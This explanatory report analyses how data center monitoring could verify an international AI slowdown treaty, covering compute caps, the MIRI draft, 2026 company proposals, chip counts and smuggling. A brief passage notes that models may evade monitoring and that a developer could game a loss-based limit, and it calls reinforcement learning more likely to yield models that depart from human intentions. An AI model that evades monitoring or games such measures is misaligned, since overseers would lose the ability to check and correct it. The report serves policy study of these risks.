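# Monitoring AI data centers to verify an international AI slowdown agreement

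## What would a slowdown agreement limit, and what would have to be checked?

A slowdown agreement is an international agreement that limits how fast or how far AI capabilities may advance. A pause is the strictest form. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Since July 2026, the leading AI companies and their staff have also made proposals, most of them much shorter and looser.

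These proposals would limit different things, some of which are far easier to check than others. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but would need access to a model to measure how capable it is.

### Basic terms

AI models run on AI chips, processors built to do many calculations at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply the power, cooling and fast connections the chips need. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's data center GPUs. One of them, the H100, is used as a unit of computing capacity. A cluster of 1,000 "H100-equivalents" can do as many calculations per second as 1,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

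Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. People count it in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion FLOP per second at the common 16-bit precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model.

Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers change it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions, without changing its weights. The same chips can do training and inference, so finding chips does not show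 what their owner is using them for.

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate jobs. Monitoring gathers evidence, for instance with cameras, power meters or satellites. Verification also includes judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping to the agreement. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a violation. In the MIRI draft, it begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can go as far as disrupting the violator's AI project.

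### Kinds of limit

Proposals for a slowdown use five kinds of limit, alone or together.

| What the agreement limits | What a verifier must show | What a data center monitor could check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | No run passes the cap, including runs split between sites or spread over time | A good part: how many chips ran, for how long and how hard |
| All new training, with inference allowed | The chips run existing models and change none of them | Part: whether power use and data traffic fit inference |
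| The number or location of AI chips | The count is complete and no large stock exists elsewhere | The chips on the site, but none that a state has hidden |
| Research on AI done by AI | Models are not developing their successors faster than the rules allow | Very little, since this research looks like other inference |
| Measured capability | The model that took the test is the real one, and its score is within the limit | Nothing without access to the model |

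A limit on capability would most directly address what people are worried about, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one. They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, and they want the halt to come before a dangerous model exists. Compute is a workable substitute because a developer can estimate it before a training run and an inspector can measure it during one.

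A fixed cap on compute would still let AI capabilities rise as algorithms improve. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use, each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third of what it was. At that rate, the parties would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level after two years to keep capabilities from rising.

Under a ban on all new training, a verifier would not have to add up FLOP, only determine whether a chip is training at all. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cabling could permit inference and block training. They think it is much harder to tell harmless inference from dangerous inference. For example, answering customers' questions and designing a model's successor both involve inference, and both could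 happen in the same room.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft combines several of these limits. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines for legal purposes as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades.

The treaty aims for worldwide membership, but the United States and China would run it. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body sets definitions, keeps registers and coordinates inspections from day to day, and either country can veto its decisions. Each country also runs its own verification effort in parallel, so neither has to trust the other or the technical body.

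The training rules depend on the size of the run:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** the treaty bans the run.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training:** the treaty bans the run. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.
- **Above 10²² FLOP but below these bans:** the developer's state must report the run in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and from China, both physically at the site, must approve it in writing. The run may use only techniques from an approved list.
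- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no report or approval is necessary.

The ban's compute limit is deliberately below the state of the art. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the limit. The separate rule for post-training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those weights, but it can restrict how much further training anyone does on them. The technical body may also grant exceptions, even above the ban's limit, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

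The treaty requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) to be in a facility that its state has declared and opened to inspection. States have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find, list and consolidate all such clusters. Owners keep their chips, and large data centers can stay where they are. States must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction.

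The rules also cover chip factories. Monitors track each new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and a plant where they cannot do this must stop making AI chips. States outside the treaty normally cannot buy AI chips or the machines for making them. The Executive Council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, because a large stock of chips shortens breakout time. Breakout time is how long a state would need to build superintelligence after deciding to leave or break the treaty.

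The figure of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit, and chips that run at half their top speed. Sixteen H100s then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which adds up to 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore complete a modest training run undetected, but a banned run would be very slow.

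By contrast, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours on the same assumptions, so occasional visits could not enforce a cap of that size there. The draft therefore requires continuous on-site verification and requires operators to switch off any AI hardware whose use the technical body cannot verify.

The last large part of the treaty restricts research, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving under the cap. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites that monitors do not see, and better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body classifies this research as "controlled", which states must monitor, or "banned", which they must stop. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Data centers offer only indirect evidence of violations.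 If inspectors find an unknown technique in a declared training run, they have reason to suspect forbidden research. The draft otherwise relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They judged in November 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but that states lacked the political will to do so. This judgment rested partly on their view that the AIs existing as of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone, which is why the draft concentrates on training. They warned that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

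### The proposals of 2026

By the following summer that assumption looked weaker. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This process, usually called recursive self-improvement, is the main worry behind all the company proposals of that year, and it is what a cap on training compute covers least well.

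Employees of the companies acted first, publishing a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement makes only one request, which is for Washington to back work between countries on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, through both technology and governance (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The 1,224 signatories asked for the means to slow down later, without calling for a slowdown now or naming a limit that a verifier could check.

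Amodei's essay of September goes further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they look at how it trains its models as well as at the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
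3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarizes the increasingly difficult agreements he described for the global step. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before a model's release, and a still harder one would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

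Data center monitoring is poorly suited to checking any of these limits. Checking a limit on the speed of AI-led research requires knowing whether people or AI systems are doing the research, and how much faster AI makes it. Evaluators working inside the company could assess that. Power meters could at most show that a lot of inference was running.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge, while also arguing for continuing to build smarter AI. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods improve. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026)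 points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not put a number on the first limit, or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

It does suggest a yardstick: perplexity. Pachocki had argued for this measure a few days earlier, in an essay that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes at length. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Take a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss and the perplexity are then

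loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. A perplexity of 10 means the same uncertainty as a choice between ten equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction, so a limit would set a temporary minimum for developers' models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site Phoenix gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite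 measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

Kaplan also warns that a developer might have an incentive to alter its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He argues that limiting only pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

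Outside analysts have reached similar conclusions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome a perplexity limit as one part of a larger regime, but rank it below other ways of pacing AI development. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models with public weights to estimate how quickly capabilities improve when perplexity stays the same. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' unpublished models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from given, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

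A monitor who only watches the building also cannot measure perplexity. Someone has to run the model on an agreed text, using the raw version from before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom release. The text would have to stay secret until the test, or a developcould train on it. Of the limits under discussion in 2026, a data center monitor could most directly check those in the MIRI draft, which apply to chips, training runs and the FLOP they use.

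### The two tasks of verification

Whatever the limit, the verifier has two tasks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define them as follows.

**The verifier has to check that declared compute is used as declared and within the rules.** Compute is "declared" if the operator itself has reported how it is used, preferably by technical means that protect the operator's secrets. The verifier first checks that the models and their outputs were produced the way the operator claims. It then checks that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a test result below some level of risk.

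To show that no large undeclared use exists, the verifier checks that the operator has accounted for all the work done at known data centers, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same job.

Suppose a company operating under the MIRI draft declares a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors check that the code, data and FLOP are consistent with the resulting model, and that the company used only approved techniques. The remaining checks may take more work. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the site can do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, and the declared run uses 2 percent of this. The company will say that the other 98 percent was inference for its customers. The verifier has to find out whether that is true, because a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit into 4 percent of the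 site's capacity. The verifier then has to find out whether the company, or its government, has another site.

The tasks also depend on each other. Even a perfect test of a declared model proves little if the developer has a stronger, undeclared one. Verifying a limit on model capability therefore also requires accounting for the chips.

Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually do all of this with confidence, using devices in and around the chips together with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect the devices to remain vulnerable to circumvention until much more research is done. They also distinguish whether a state is obeying a technical rule from whether the rule makes anyone safer. Verification addresses only the first question.

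Their confidence applies to large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of AI chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A verification system could therefore meet their standard and still miss a training run that the treaty forbids.

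## Why would a treaty watch data centers?

Treaty proposals usually focus on data centers because that is where the chips are, and chips are easier to find, count and withhold than the other main inputs to advanced AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Someone can copy a data set or a program and send it across a border unseen, and an outsider cannot measure what a research team knows.

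### The case for compute

The argument is almost three years older than the company proposals of 2026. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a worldwide compute cap in November 2023, and Girish Sastry and colleagues published a general account, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, cites both works and gives the argument in five steps:

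1. Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute. The amount that goes into training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
2. Outsiders can detect compute on this scale, because it takes large clusters of machines, often in large data centers.
3. Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever controls the chips can keep others from using them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.
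4. Inspectors can measure it, for example by the chips' speed, their memory and the connections between them.
5. Few companies control it. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

The chips also have few designers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through public records, estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for a large majority of the world's AI compute.

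The need for compute is the most debatable of the five points, since better algorithms keep reducing how much compute a given capability takes. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, still expect hardware to remain a useful point of control, because AI has to run on hardware and specialized chips greatly outperform other chips. They also distinguish what a state can learn alone from what it can learn with the other side's cooperation. Satellites and spies can reveal roughly how much computing and power capacity a rival is building, but they do not reliably show what the chips are calculating. Data centers suit both kinds of checking, because a rival can see them from outside and the parties can agree to let inspectors and measuring devices in.

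### How large is a training run?

The number of chips that a training run needs follows from its size, its length and the speed of the chips:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds)

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 percent of their peak speed. Each chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in the 100 days, so the run takes about 29,000 chips.

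An H100 is rated at 700 watts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, network and cooling need electricity too. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run draws about 40 megawatts, a little less than a small city such as Albany, New York, uses.

Training runs have since become larger and chips faster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's B200, a common chip in the large data centers of 2026, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. It needs roughly 2.6 kilowatts, including cooling, judging by the power and computing capacity of a large site in Abilene, Texas. A run of Grok 4's size would take 58,000 B200s 100 days and draw about 150 megawatts.

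The biggest training runs of late 2026 may be much larger than Grok 4's, but companies publish little about them. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the table includes a hypothetical run five times the size of Grok 4's. It also includes the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Training run, over 100 days | Chip | Number of chips | Power with cooling |
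|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | H100 | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | H100 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | H100 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | B200 | 58,000 | 150 MW |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (hypothetical) | B200 | 290,000 | 750 MW |

The case for watching large sites is therefore strongest when the treaty's limit is close to the frontier. A developer can hardly disguise a new load of 150 megawatts, let alone 750. A run at MIRI's limit needs less than half a megawatt, and nobody could identify it from its power supply. A verifier enforcing such a low limit has to know where the chips are, including those in small clusters.

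### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of individual data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements. The table shows the five largest by power in late November 2026, with a large Chinese site for comparison. The power figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent.

| Site | Owner | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
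|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

On the worked example's assumptions, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in ten days if the whole site worked on it. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center of December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month. But such sites usually do many things at once, so a data center's size sets an upper bound on the training inside it without showing how much takes place.

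Outsiders can work out a lot about a data center, as the Horinger site shows. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, analysts used satellite images to follow the construction from October 2023 onward. They judged that a building had started operating when it was structurally complete and the images showed colored streaks on its cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning. Cars parked in front and water vapor above the towers were further clues. By August 2026, three buildings were running.

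Estimating compute from such observations is less certain. If analysts know the number and type of chips, they estimate a site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the power that each chip's server draws. Otherwise, they infer the power from the visible cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), these power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity, so a verifier who knew a site's power but not its chips could be far off about its compute.

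Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028.

A treaty that covered only the sites in Epoch AI's database, though, would leave out more than half of the world's AI compute. In September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the total. The rest is not necessarily secret, since the database concentrates on big, recent sites and smaller ones are harder to find.

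### Who holds the chips

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar split, 75 and 15 percent, for the clusters in its data set. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover more than four fifths of the world's AI compute.

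Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world total, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of that estimate is capacity rented outside China, much of it in Southeast Asia. Inspectors who visited only the United States and China would miss it, so the countries that host these data centers would also have to take part.

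Ownership by company is almost as concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone held about a quarter.

AI developers often train their models on chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether owned or rented. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some of these figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.5 million.

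When one company owns the chips and another trains the models, a verifier can question both. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would check the notification before giving them access to the chips. Banks already verify their customers' identities in a similar way. A developer can avoid this check by renting chips in a country outside the system. The check also does little when the same company owns the chips and trains the models, as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do.

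### The other places to watch

A treaty could instead focus on other points between chip manufacturing and the use of a finished model, each of which would give the verifier something that a data center cannot.

| Where to watch | What the verifier gains | What the verifier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Evidence of how hard the chips work, and a place to install measuring devices | Any chips kept elsewhere |
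| Chip factories | Very few sites, and a count of chips before they scatter | Any control over existing chips, or knowledge of what chips do |
| Individual chips | A record that covers small sites as well as large ones | Knowledge of what the chips do |
| Laboratories and staff | Evidence about research methods and intentions | Certainty, since people can keep silent or lie |
| Finished models | A direct measure of capability | The chance to act before a dangerous model exists |

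In its *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, MIRI advises governments to track chips rather than data centers, because many data centers train no AI and the chip supply chain, which passes through very few companies, is easier to secure. MIRI also warns that if inspectors watch only large data centers, a cheater has a reason to spread a training run across many small ones. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must also cover small data centers.

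MIRI's first reason is a sound argument against treating all data centers alike, since many contain no AI chips, but it is weaker for those that have them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as biology, image generation, choosing what people see on social media, and running smaller companies' models. But a site that uses its chips for such work could switch to training within a month.

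A register of chips would be a large undertaking. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The register would also have to include chips sold before it began, some of them smuggled. Even a perfect register would show only where each chip is. To find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model, someone would still have to look at the data center. MIRI's draft treaty therefore covers both the chips and the data centers.

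David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most robust way to stop the development of more powerful AI would be to intervene even earlier, by no longer making the chips or building and maintaining the factories that produce them. In the testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he called technical verification, such as a list of permitted AI systems or location tracking, more complicated and less robust. He thinks there may be only a few years left, so he wants governments to act at once rather than wait for a perfect solution.

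The great advantage of Krueger's proposal is that inspectors only have to confirm that a factory makes no AI chips, without having to tell permitted calculations from forbidden ones. A halt in chip production would also take effect quickly, because the total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it would otherwise triple again, a one-year halt would leave the world with a third of the compute it would have had. A state could not easily make up the loss in secret because, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), chip production already limits the growth of AI compute and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

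The halt would have to include China's own chip industry, which is small by comparison. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

A halt to chip production would leave existing chips in use. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 140 simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size, each lasting 100 days. Even with no new chips, developers could keep training large models and improving their algorithms for years. A halt would also affect every other user of AI chips, including those who have nothing to do with frontier models. It would slow the growth of the problem and make the chips easier to count later, but a government that wanted to stop training now would still need to monitor the chips already in use.

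Laboratory staff can provide a different kind of evidence. An employee may know that a company is planning a forbidden run, has found a much more efficient training method, or has let AI systems take over its research. MIRI points out that whistleblowers have exposed misconduct in other sensitive industries, and suggests prearranged interviews with insiders as an additional check. Such evidence is hard to rely on because people in a secret state program may be loyal to it or afraid to talk, and inspectors cannot conclude from their silence that nothing is happening. Interviews are most useful for deciding where to inspect and for explaining inconsistent measurements.

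Finished models are the hardest to control because a model is a file. Its owner can copy it, hide it or give testers a weaker version. Inspectors can't rely on examining the model's inner workings either, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current methods for doing so inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. They could instead test what the model can do, but MIRI finds that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

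## Could chips or whole data centers be kept hidden?

A state could probably not hide a frontier-sized data center for long. It could hide a much smaller one, which might be enough to violate a strict agreement. Verifiers would search for undeclared chips by comparing the number that factories have made with the number that states have declared. They would also look for signs of undeclared sites, such as unusual heat or power use, and for employees willing to talk.

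### How much hidden compute would matter

The MIRI draft treaty lets clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, or two ordinary eight-chip servers, go unregistered. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach the treaty's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 73 days to reach its post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP. The weights of many strong models are public, so someone with two unregistered servers could download such a model and post-train it beyond the cap.

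Other proposals set much higher caps. Two of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need to reach each cap.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10²³ FLOP (MIRI, post-training) | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI, training) | 10²⁷ FLOP (highest cap proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
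| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 117 days |

These times assume the same chip speed that Scher and colleagues used, which favors the cheater. At the slower speed used earlier to estimate the size of frontier training runs, they would be about two and a half times as long.

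A thousand hidden chips could therefore exceed MIRI's cap in under two weeks, but would be of little use for exceeding a cap of 10²⁷. Enforcing the higher cap mainly requires finding sites with tens of thousands of chips, while enforcing MIRI's requires finding sites as small as a server room.

Better algorithms would make small clusters more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the registration limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues warn that without the treaty's restrictions on research, monitoring would eventually have to cover consumer computers.

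### Counting the chips

Chip accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse:

unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips declared − chips destroyed

A large remainder shows that chips are missing, but not where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the full paper behind MIRI's advice to track chips, proposes locating the chips once and then monitoring them with inspections and cameras, or eventually with chips that report their own location. The first count is therefore the hardest. If monitors track every new chip from the factory onward, only chips sold before the treaty can be missing.

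Public figures show how large the error in such a count can be. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue and chip prices. Its four quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100 and H200 chips, and the upper ends of their 90 percent ranges add up to 3.14 million.

Suppose the owners of these chips declare 2.60 million and prove that they have destroyed another 70,000.

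| | Output as estimated | Output at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Produced in 2024 | 2.67 million | 3.14 million |
| Declared (hypothetical) | 2.60 million | 2.60 million |
| Destroyed (hypothetical) | 0.07 million | 0.07 million |
| Unexplained remainder | 0 | about 460,000 |

The account appears to balance, but 460,000 chips could still be missing, enough to repeat the training of Grok 4 in about a month. This figure is close to a worst case because all four quarterly estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, which would happen if Epoch AI had overestimated the price of a chip all year. If the four errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and could hide about 230,000 chips.

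Under a treaty, inspectors would have the manufacturers' sales records and serial numbers, so they could count far more accurately than Epoch AI can from outside. But 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so even a 1 percent error would be 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's count of 20 million chips includes some that have been delivered and are ready to install but are not yet running. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Inspectors would have to find the other four million in warehouses and on building sites.

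Old chips are also a problem because Epoch AI does not subtract retired ones from its count. Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100 chips in 2022, which together have the computing capacity of about 220,000 H100s. Many may still work. The draft treaty requires inspectors to certify a chip's destruction, but this does not help with chips that companies threw away before the treaty. If an owner says it scrapped 5,000 A100s in 2025, inspectors may have no way to check.

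Ownership records narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, for which it has no full breakdown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the chips in this last group too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, because a million H100s is more than Microsoft has at its Atlanta site.

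### Smuggled chips and Chinese production

Many of the chips whose location is uncertain are probably in China. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions for years. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Scher and colleagues had earlier estimated the number at 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

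The Chinese government might be able to find and declare chips that smugglers hid from the United States. But the chips' owners may be reluctant to come forward, because they would have to admit how they got them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips outright or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored facility. A promise not to prosecute would probably also help.

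A recent criminal case suggests that inspections can also fail. On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against a Chinese electronics executive. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that they accuse him of conspiring with other businessmen to divert servers to China for a company called Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left for China. No court has yet ruled on these charges. If they are true, replicas can deceive inspectors who only count boxes in a rack, so treaty inspectors would need to confirm that each box contains working chips.

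Outsiders cannot estimate China's own chip production from the published revenue of an American company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, made about 45,000 H100-equivalents in each of the first three quarters of 2024. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures of 132,000 for Huawei and 2.96 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI compute in China, at least on paper, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused.

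Estimates for Huawei are very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for one Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, ranges from 6,250 to 25,000 units for a single quarter of 2024. Epoch AI warns against taking such ranges too literally because it has no revenue figures to base them on.

If Huawei kept producing at its late-2025 rate and left a tenth of its output undeclared for a year, about 53,000 H100-equivalents would be outside the monitoring system. They could reach MIRI's training cap in five or six hours, but would need about nine months to repeat the training of Grok 4.

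Inspectors at the factories would make this kind of cheating harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not currently feasible because such factories are too large and complex, so the main risk is that known factories underreport their output. Inspectors could compare a factory's declared output with its supplies. For instance, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which according to Koopmanschap and Barten only three companies make. If a factory took in memory for 100,000 chips but declared only 80,000, inspectors could ask its operator to account for the difference.

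### What satellites can see

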